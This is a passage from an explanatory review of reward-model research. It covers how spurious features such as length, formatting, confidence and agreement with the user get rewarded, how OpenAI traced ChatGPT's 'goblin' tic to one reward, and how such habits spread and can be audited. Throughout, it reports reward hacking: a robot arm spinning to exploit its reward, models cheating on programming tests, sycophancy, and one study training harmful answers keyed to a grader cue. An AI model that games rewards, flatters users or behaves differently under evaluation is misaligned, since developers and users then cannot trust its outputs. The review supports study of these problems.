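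In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. The better movements in the training data happened to be slightly faster, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. This did little harm to its ranking of recorded movements. But the policy could spin the arm far faster than anything in the data, fast enough that even a small weight on speed gave spinning a higher predicted reward than reaching the target. Performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left in more of these irrelevant inputs, or distractors. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

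Noise in the preferences made the policies worse, even though the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. The researchers simulated raters who chose probabilistically, gave less weight to the early part of a movement, skipped pairs in which both movements were bad, or made mistakes 10% of the time. With probabilistic choices and with skipped pairs, the reward model was at least as accurate as with perfect raters, but the policies were far worse.

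They also hid the information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task. The success rate dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the information. This resembles the noisy quality estimate above. Without the feature that mattered, the reward model put too much weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements.

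As a safeguard, Tien and colleagues tried one form of penalty for policies that leave the training data, but performance got worse. The penalty came from another learned network, which the policy could also exploit.

### What current reward models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested language reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people gave their preferences on 100 pairs per feature.

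The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and the reward models did so in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. The models chose the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The list result is less concerning because people usually preferred the lists too, and the disagreement rate was only about 15%. Lists are a spurious feature here only if the designers did not want to satisfy raters' taste in layout.

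To find where these preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset behind all four reward models. Raters chose the response with lists 65.5% of the time when only one response used them, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data, but part of this magnification comes from the measurement. If two responses differ only in jargon, even a tiny positive weight on jargon makes the model choose the one with more of it every time. A high win rate therefore means that the bonus is consistent, but not necessarily large. Even a small bonus affects a policy, as the verbal tic example showed.

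Length bias has also changed direction in some newer models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gave five reward models an incorrect and a correct answer to a school maths problem, with the correct answer either about 170 words long or stretched to about 480. An older model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was long. They had learned to penalise verbosity so strongly that they scored some wrong answers above correct ones.

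All five models also favoured confident answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, and the models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. To measure agreement bias, Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The scores also correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models, typically at about 0.1 but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some.

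### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also lower its loss by memorising individual comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (July 2026) measured this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using two collections of conversations, PRISM (about 58,000 preference pairs) and COMMUNITY (about 137,000). For each collection, they trained 25 copies of a small reward model on overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 copies trained on it gave to the rater's choice, minus the average for the other five.

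Pairs that went against a simple rule tended to have high scores. The models generalised readily to pairs in which raters preferred a long answer or one that complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which raters preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised group included single-word preferred answers. The Bradley-Terry gradient suggests that memorising these exceptions could do lasting harm. Once the model confidently predicts an exception, $1-p$ is close to zero and the pair barely reduces the length weight any further. The model then fits its training data well while still favouring length in new conversations.

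Some of what the models memorised came from how researchers assembled the data. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models associated particular models' styles with being preferred. They predicted poorly on unseen pairs in which a usually favoured model had lost. In COMMUNITY, memorisation was high for raters with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these raters and the others in English proficiency or topics, but nearly all came from a second wave of recruitment.

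Memorisation also rose with the strength of a rater's preference, so the models used capacity on easy pairs. PRISM's training loss used preference strength, which may have produced part of this pattern, but the same relationship appeared for COMMUNITY, whose loss did not use it. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that estimates from five held-out runs per pair are noisy and that their analysis finds associations rather than causes. A scaled-down experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

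### Corrections that name the feature

Developers who know which feature is spurious can add training comparisons in which the response with that feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with *counterfactual data augmentation*. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the preferred response unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

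The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. In the 70% example, if a developer starts with 1,000 pairs and adds 400 in which the shorter answer wins, the length weight falls to zero. If the developer adds 1,000 instead, the longer answer wins only 35% of the time and the weight becomes −0.62. Because the augmented pairs always put the feature on the losing side, the developer must know how much data to add as well as which feature to correct. Overall accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed. The researchers did not train a policy on the corrected models, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

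Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal representation without retraining it. To find a direction for length, they averaged the model's final internal vectors for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the result to a vector $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the vector $h$ of every new response before computing its score:

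$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In the DeBERTa model, removing the direction associated with length cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also used the models to pick the best of 64 generated answers, which is closer to how a policy uses the score. In that test, average accuracy on school maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the length-controlled win rate on general prompts improved for four of the five models. The same method failed for agreement bias, because removing the relevant direction also weakened the models' preference for agreeing with users who were right.

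*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise works from a list of known features, which it measures by counting things such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty stops agreement from increasing while changing the usual trained policy as little as possible, but it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

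### When pressure moves to another feature

Penalising one spurious feature can strengthen another. Suppose the reward becomes $r - \lambda \ell$, where $\ell$ is length. By the covariance rule, the frequency of any other feature $f$ then changes at the rate

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f, r) - \lambda \operatorname{Cov}(f, \ell)$$

If the policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the second covariance is negative, and the penalty increases confidence.

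Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this in training. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a leading reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Runs without the penalty showed none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. It is less clear that accuracy fell because pressure moved to confidence, since shorter answers could have reduced accuracy directly.

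In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing a personal conflict, responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy in such conversations, although the GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy.

Reward-model benchmarks cannot rule out such side effects. Many benchmarks now target style directly. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses RM-Bench-Hard, where the better answer has the plainer style, and a new set of pairs in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. But these benchmarks contain fixed responses, while the side effects depend on the covariance among the policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with identical benchmark results, can improve one starting policy and harm another,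 even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

A policy gains only from score differences between answers to the same prompt, and a correlation across all prompts does not isolate these. One published length correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four newest of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

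Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. Twelve showed that the policy improved but did not report enough about other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the new evaluations. The other 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true performance. They recommend testing a corrected model with at least two different starting policies and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

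### Separating factors without naming them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (January 2026) presents a method intended to address spurious features without listing them and fixing them one at a time. In its causal graph, the prompt and response determine two sets of hidden factors, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$. The set $z^c$ contains what should affect the reward, and $z^{nc}$ contains everything else, such as length and style. The method tries to remove the arrow from $z^{nc}$ to the reward.

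A language model first turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$. An encoder maps $h$ to the two sets of factors, and the reward is a linear function of $z^c$ alone. The encoder and the reward function train together on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

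The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each set of factors can carry, and the reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two sets together to preserve $h$. The last term uses an adversary, a small network trained to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$. A *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove the information about preferences that the adversary finds in $z^{nc}$.

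The method does not require anyone to name the spurious features, but it assumes that these losses will sort them correctly. The losses do not guarantee this, because they separate what predicts preferences from what does not, and a spurious feature can predict preferences. In the 70% example, length does, so the adversary would drive it out of $z^{nc}$, and the Bradley-Terry loss would benefit from having it in $z^c$, where it affects the reward. Only the limit on information in $z^c$ works against this, and it applies equally to useful information.

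The method nevertheless did well when the researchers planted a feature in the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses. Compared with unaltered training data, the altered data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the factored model's by 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but does not split it into two sets, lost 4.0 points, which suggests that limiting information accounts for much of the protection.

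The factored model also produced better policies. On two familiar sets of maths problems, policies trained with PPO averaged 74.0% with the factored model, 72.5% with GoalRM (another method for learning better representations) and 67.8% with a standard reward model. On five other sets, the averages were 89.6%, 88.5% and 83.1%. These scores measure only whether final answers are correct, so a more appealing style could not have raised them. InfoRM's policy averaged only 48.0% on the familiar problems, although its reward model was just 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one at ranking pairs.

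The evidence is weaker for open-ended dialogue because the judge was another language model, Qwen3-Max. The policy trained with the factored model beat the standard one in 54.8% of comparisons and lost 12.1%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so such a judge may reward some of the habits the method is supposed to remove.

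## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond where it was rewarded

Developers often reward a behaviour on only some prompts, but it sometimes *spreads* to contexts where it never earned a reward. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a habit more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on others. It can also happen when developers train later models on the outputs of earlier ones, because a habit in those outputs then enters the training data.

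### The goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI explained the habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in a check on verbal tics. Since the model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

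Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, this time mostly in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which gave the model extra instructions. The instructions for Nerdy were to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it (66.7/2.5 compared with 33.3/97.5).

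OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

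OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarding playful responses, some of which contain the tic, makes the tic more common in rollouts. Developers then use some rollouts for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and the model becomes even more likely to produce the tic. The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

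OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which tells the model not to mention six named creatures, or any other animal, unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the words but does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

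### How strong the goblin evidence is

This is a company's report on its own product. It gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise could mean that a word went from appearing in 4 of every 100,000 responses to 11, or from 4 of every 100 to 11.

The clustering of mentions under Nerdy is weaker evidence that the reward caused them than it looks. The prompt itself includes a request for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask it different questions. The rates of mentions with and without the prompt also rose by nearly the same proportion during the training that OpenAI tracked. If both rates triple, a 78-fold gap between them stays 78-fold, so that training can explain little of the gap. The gap must come mainly from the prompt, the users or earlier training.

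The audit is better evidence because it compares outputs for the same task. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that produces 76.2% (16 of 21). If the reward had been equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words in each dataset, it would have favoured them in 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation, although searching through several reward signals makes a chance finding somewhat more likely. OpenAI also does not give the size of the score difference, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy.

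The audit also doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, since responses that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same response and scoring it again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

The earlier two-parameter model would predict this nearly equal relative rise, because raising its second parameter, $b$, multiplies the odds of the tic by the same factor on every prompt. If the tic starts in 1% of responses with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% without it, tripling the odds raises these to about 3% and 0.03%. Users would notice the increase far more with the Nerdy prompt. But any other part of training that favoured creature words on all prompts would produce the same pattern. A parallel run without the Nerdy reward could rule this out.

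### Shared weights or reused outputs

OpenAI's evidence does not settle whether the feedback loop spread the habit to ChatGPT's other modes, as The Decoder says it did. The habit became more common without the Nerdy prompt during training, while developers reuse outputs mainly between rounds of training. This suggests that shared weights spread the habit. But earlier fine-tuning on responses full of goblins could have made it easier to spread, so both routes could have contributed in GPT-5.5.

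Fine-tuning on reused outputs can have a large effect if developers remove the prompts that produced them. Suppose that 10% of the fine-tuning examples are Nerdy responses, that 20% of these contain the tic, and that only 0.2% of the other examples do. If the Nerdy prompt stays attached, the model can learn to associate the tic with that prompt. If developers remove the prompt, the tic appears in about 2.2% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.2%) of what look like ordinary responses, which is about 11 times the rate in the other examples, without any further reward.

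To separate the two routes, researchers could start with several copies of one model. They would train one copy with the Nerdy reward and another without it, then measure how often each mentions goblins on ordinary prompts, before reusing any outputs as training data. Any difference between these copies must come through shared weights. They would then fine-tune a third copy, which never received the reward, on outputs from the first. Any increase in goblins in this copy would come from the data. A fourth copy would train on the same outputs with the creature examples replaced, to test whether filtering them out is enough to prevent the increase. OpenAI's fixes don't separate the two routes because the company changed the reward and the data together.

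### Training with thinking switched off

Behaviour can also spread from another context into the one where training takes place. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models that can answer in two modes using the same weights. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. With thinking off, the prompt supplies an empty, already closed thinking block, and the model goes straight to its response. They call it "thinking leakage" when thinking-mode behaviour appears with thinking off. This is a form of spread, but it need not involve credit for a spurious feature.

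They trained three sizes of the model on maths problems using GRPO, always with thinking off. The reward depended only on the final answer. On 90 problems from the AIME, an American competition, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflective words such as "wait" and "hmm" increased from 1.3 to 13 per response. With thinking on, the original model scored 0.74 with responses of 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, so training had closed only part of the gap between the two modes.

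Zhu and colleagues also used the original model to measure how closely each response resembled thinking-mode text. They compared the probability the original model assigned to the response in thinking mode with the probability it assigned with thinking off. When both models responded with thinking off, the trained model's response scored as more thinking-like than the original model's in 94% of comparisons.

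Longer text could resemble thinking without the model itself having changed, so they also compared internal activations on identical text. They first gave the original model a fixed set of responses in each mode and averaged its activations at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that points from thinking off to thinking on. They then gave the same responses to the trained model with thinking off and subtracted the original model's activations in that mode, which gives the change due to training, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The *activation shift* measures how far this change goes in the direction of $\mathbf{v}$:

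$$\alpha = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means movement as large as the full difference between the modes. Qwen3-8B reached 0.56, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.40, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.21. In the largest model, training also moved the activations perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ by 0.58 times its length, so about half of the change was not along this direction.

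### Removing the gain

A shift that accompanies better accuracy may not cause it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues first used the original model alone to find eight directions in each layer that captured the main differences between the modes. Then, while the trained model wrote an answer, they had the original model read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, they replaced only the part of the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original model's.

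Each test used 180 answers. The original model got 34 right and the trained model got 74, a gain of 40. Replacing the trained model's values along the thinking directions with the original model's lowered its score to 44, which removed 30 of the 40, or 75% of the gain. Exchanging the eight directions along which activations varied most removed 9, and exchanging eight random directions removed none. In the reverse test, putting the trained model's values into the original model raised its score from 34 to 54, half of the gain. The percentages are rough because there were so few answers, but exchanging the thinking directions had a much larger effect than exchanging random ones.

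This seems to happen because training weakened a signal that normally keeps the model from thinking. The evidence comes from the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In each model, only five to seven heads direct at least 10% of their attention to the empty thinking block. Blocking the 5% of heads that attend to it most moved the original 8B model 78% of the way to thinking mode, while blocking the same number of random heads moved it 3%. One head that attends to the block could alone reproduce 44% of the shift from training.

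### Why correct answers favoured thinking

Thinking was not part of the reward, but responses that resembled thinking were more often correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the original 8B model, with thinking off, to each of 256 questions and split them into groups of five, as in training. Within a group, correct responses ranked 3 percentile points higher than wrong ones on how closely they resembled thinking. By the covariance rule, even this small difference pushes the policy towards thinking.

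They then computed a single GRPO update from these responses and applied it to a fresh copy of the model. The activation shift rose by 0.0075. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, so that reward no longer matched correctness, the shift fell by 0.0022. Giving every response the same positive weight raised it by only 0.0006. The increase therefore came mainly from which responses earned the reward, not from training on the model's own text.

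A feature can spread without being spurious. Longer reasoning, for example, probably does help the model solve these problems. Adding the thinking direction to the original model's activations with thinking off raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60, though the responses also became much longer and a quarter ran out of space. A weaker version of this intervention produced as many reflection words, such as "wait", as the trained model did, but reached an accuracy of only 0.29, compared with the trained model's 0.43. These words alone therefore do not explain the improvement.

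A stray closing marker is a better candidate for a spurious feature. With thinking off, the thinking block is already closed, so another closing marker serves no purpose, and the original model produced none in 1,260 responses. Zhu and colleagues scaled up the total weight change from training. At 1.5 times its size, 6% of responses contained a closing marker, and at three times, 51% did. The marker came 91% of the way through a typical response, close to the 92% seen in thinking mode, and the text after it usually resembled a final answer. No response contained an opening marker.

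The marker appeared only after the researchers had amplified the update, so no user of the trained model would have seen it. It is still unusually clear evidence of transfer through shared weights. Reward can hardly have strengthened the marker directly if it was absent from the responses, and nobody had added thinking-mode text to the training data. The update strengthened something that thinking mode also uses, which made the marker more likely too.

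### Other habits traced to reward

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. It reviews research on words such as "delve", which language models overuse in scientific writing. Preference training is a plausible cause, but the mechanism remains unsettled. The review also found few comparable measurements for the newest models. OpenAI's account is therefore unusual in tracing one word back to one reward.

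*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) measured similar habits under more controlled conditions. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters was trained for 200 steps, either to reply as a counsellor or to write short stories, with a reward model for each task. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward models' scores kept rising while scores on outside tests of counselling and writing peaked and then fell.

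In a second counselling run, a language model periodically searched for suspicious habits and added penalties for them. "Okay" spread at the same pace as before until a penalty for it took effect, and then declined. So the habit responded to the reward, but this does not prove that the reward model rewarded the word itself. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 additional comparisons in which responses with the habits lost. The new policy developed mostly different habits, and its score on the outside test again rose and then fell.

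Habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story run, the share of reasoning passages that named the Reddit forum from which the prompts came rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns may transfer from the responses to the reasoning. A more direct explanation is that GRPO and its variants also use the response's reward to update the reasoning tokens. If passages that named the forum tended to precede higher-scoring stories, the update would have strengthened them without any transfer. Thinking about the forum's readers may have helped the model write stories that scored higher.

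A required format can also spread between tasks. *RLAR* (2026) reports on Qwen3-8B models that had to put their answers after four hash marks in one set of maths problems and inside a box in another. After training with any of three reward models, they used the box for both sets and scored 0.00 on the first because of the format, not the arithmetic. *RLAR* treats this as exploitation of the reward, but if the reward models ignored the format, nothing in training would have kept the two formats separate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that put stray non-English tokens in the middle of stories after training directly on a self-verification signal.

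### When a habit stays where it was rewarded

Shared weights can also hold a habit back. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, write the effect of all prompts on one response as a sum of covariances. If $y$ is a response to prompt $x$ and there are $N$ prompts, then under small, exact gradient steps

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \operatorname{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

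The term $K$ measures how much a change in the weights that favours response $y'$ on prompt $x'$ also favours $y$ on prompt $x$. If each prompt had its own weights, $K$ would be zero between different prompts, and a habit learned on one could not spread to another. With shared weights, training on a prompt where a habit raises reward usually makes the habit more likely on other prompts, and training on a prompt where it lowers reward makes it less likely.

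The researchers tested this on a tiny network that multiplied single digits, using 64 problems as prompts. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded responses on average. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared the same one, the average after training was 16.0%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, rising by 60 percentage points on average.

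Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer made any clear difference, so shared weights were responsible for the contrast. The fall to 2.5% did not depend on them, since wrong answers that belonged to a single problem became about as rare in the separate copies. A finer measure is the log odds of a wrong answer against the right one. Compared with separate copies, sharing weights lowered the log odds by 1.0 on average when every problem had its own wrong answer and raised them by 2.1 when all the problems had the same one. A two-digit answer is very different from a verbal habit, and the size of the learning steps affected whether the wrong answers became more or less common. The result still suggests a reason why the goblins spread. If the rewards outside the Nerdy personality neither favored nor penalized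 creature words, training on ordinary prompts would not have made those words rarer again.

Training on contrasting prompts can confine a habit almost entirely to the prompts where it was rewarded. In one experiment, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded a model for answering harmful requests only when an opening paragraph claimed that the user was one of the model's graders. Every request appeared in training both with and without this paragraph. By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and under 1% without it. The paragraph was an arbitrary cue, so the model did not need an existing association to distinguish the two cases.

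Without such contrasts, a similar prompt may be enough to bring out a habit. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) discusses behaviours that developers tried to tie to a special prompt during fine-tuning but that came back under similar prompts. This may be relevant to the goblins in Codex, since OpenAI calls Codex "quite nerdy".

Developers often want a rewarded habit to spread beyond the prompts used in training. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to use no more access to a computer than its task required. During training, a long prompt reminded the agent to limit its access. The trained agent completed 97.63% of routine tasks safely with that prompt and 97.39% with a one-line prompt. The same change of prompt lowered the untrained model's rate from 61.65% to 57.95%. A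 method that tied every behaviour to its training prompt would prevent unwanted habits from spreading, but it would also have made this training useless under any other prompt.

How far a habit spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two families of models on ways to cheat in programming tests, then tested them on ways they had not seen. Qwen models cheated more only when explicitly asked to, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not they were asked. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a reproduction of earlier work by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OLMo and GPT-OSS models consistently learned to cheat on programming tasks, but misbehaviour outside those tasks appeared only in some models and runs.

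## Detecting which features a policy or reward relies on

OpenAI counted uses of the word "goblin" because a researcher had already noticed it. Most methods for detecting a spurious feature also start with a suspected feature, and they differ in how much they can prove about it. The strongest evidence comes from changing that feature and checking whether the policy acts differently. Correlations in scores, training logs or a network's internal activity are often easier to collect but also easier to misread.

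### Separating the feature from the cause

A behavioural test runs a trained policy in situations that separate the suspected feature from the real cause of reward. For the key room, a tester could build four kinds of room: one with the key on the red tile, as in training; one with the key on a grey tile and the red tile elsewhere; one with a red tile and no key; and one with neither. The tester runs the policy many times in each and records where the agent goes first. An agent that follows colour will walk to the red tile whether or not the key is on it. The room with neither object shows how often the agent crosses those spots by accident. Destinations are more informative than scores, because a low score could mean either that the agent followed the wrong goal or that it got lost.

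Language models allow a closer comparison, because a tester can give the model the same question with and without the feature. The tool-use experiments used such counterfactual pairs to measure shortcuts. One control is to replace the feature with an unrelated tag of the same length. If the tag causes just as many needless searches, the model is probably reacting to an odd-looking prompt. Another control is to test a model trained without the feature. If that model reacts to the feature just as strongly, training did not create the habit.

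When these tests fail, it is usually because the edit changes too much or the wrong thing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort changes to a game's screen into three kinds. A *distortion* alters the pixels but not the state of the game, as when the opponent's paddle in Pong became invisible but stayed in play. A *semantics-preserving* intervention alters the state but keeps the concept under study, as a mirror image does. A *fat-hand* intervention, a term from causal modelling, also alters something relevant that the tester meant to leave alone. For example, moving an agent to a new position changes its distance from every enemy.

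### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a model searches needlessly on 2% of questions without a cue and 7% with it. If the tester uses different questions for the two conditions, the number needed in each is

$$n = (z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two rates. Setting $z_{\alpha}$ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting $z_{\beta}$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The square of their sum is about 7.85, so $n$ = 7.85 × 0.0847 / 0.0025, or about 266 trials per condition. With 100 trials per condition, the test would miss the difference about 60% of the time. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect, with about 786 per condition needed to tell 2% from 4.5%.

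Matched pairs can need fewer trials because some questions invite a search with or without the cue. When the same question appears in both conditions, these cases cancel out. Let $b$ be the share of questions on which the model searches only with the cue, and $c$ the share on which it searches only without it. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = (z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

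The difference $b - c$ is still 0.05. If every question that triggers a search without the cue also triggers one with it, then $b$ = 0.05 and $c$ = 0, and about 150 pairs are enough, which takes 300 runs instead of 532. If the model's two answers to a question are unrelated, $b$ = 0.0686 and $c$ = 0.0186, and the formula gives 266 again. Language models usually fall between these two cases, because random sampling can change the answer to the same question.

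Both formulas assume independent trials. Two hundred responses to one prompt measure the habit only on that prompt, and even thousands of trials with one trained model measure it only in that model. To find out whether the training method reliably produces the habit, researchers need to count how many separate training runs show it, but many of the experiments on spurious features had one run per condition.

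### Auditing the reward model

A reward audit tests the reward model directly, so it can show, before any policy has learned a habit, whether that habit would earn a higher score. The simplest audit samples many responses to the same prompt, splits them by whether they contain the feature, and compares the average scores. Keeping the prompt fixed removes differences between easy and hard questions, but the responses still differ in many ways. If answers with bullet points average 300 words and answers without them average 150, a reward model that rewards only length will appear to favour bullet points. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative film reviews that also contain more typos. Comparing average scores can then show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

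Comparing the average reward of responses with and without a feature is confounded, but it still predicts which features the first updates will make more common, provided the responses come from the policy about to be trained. By the covariance rule, the gap in average reward determines how fast a feature initially spreads. The comparison does not identify which of these features the reward model responds to.

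To find out whether a reward model relies on a feature, an auditor has to edit the responses. The auditor instructs a language model to add or remove the feature in each response and change nothing else, then has the reward model score both versions. In practice, the language model changes other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction, so comparing an original with its rewrite also measures the effect of better spelling.

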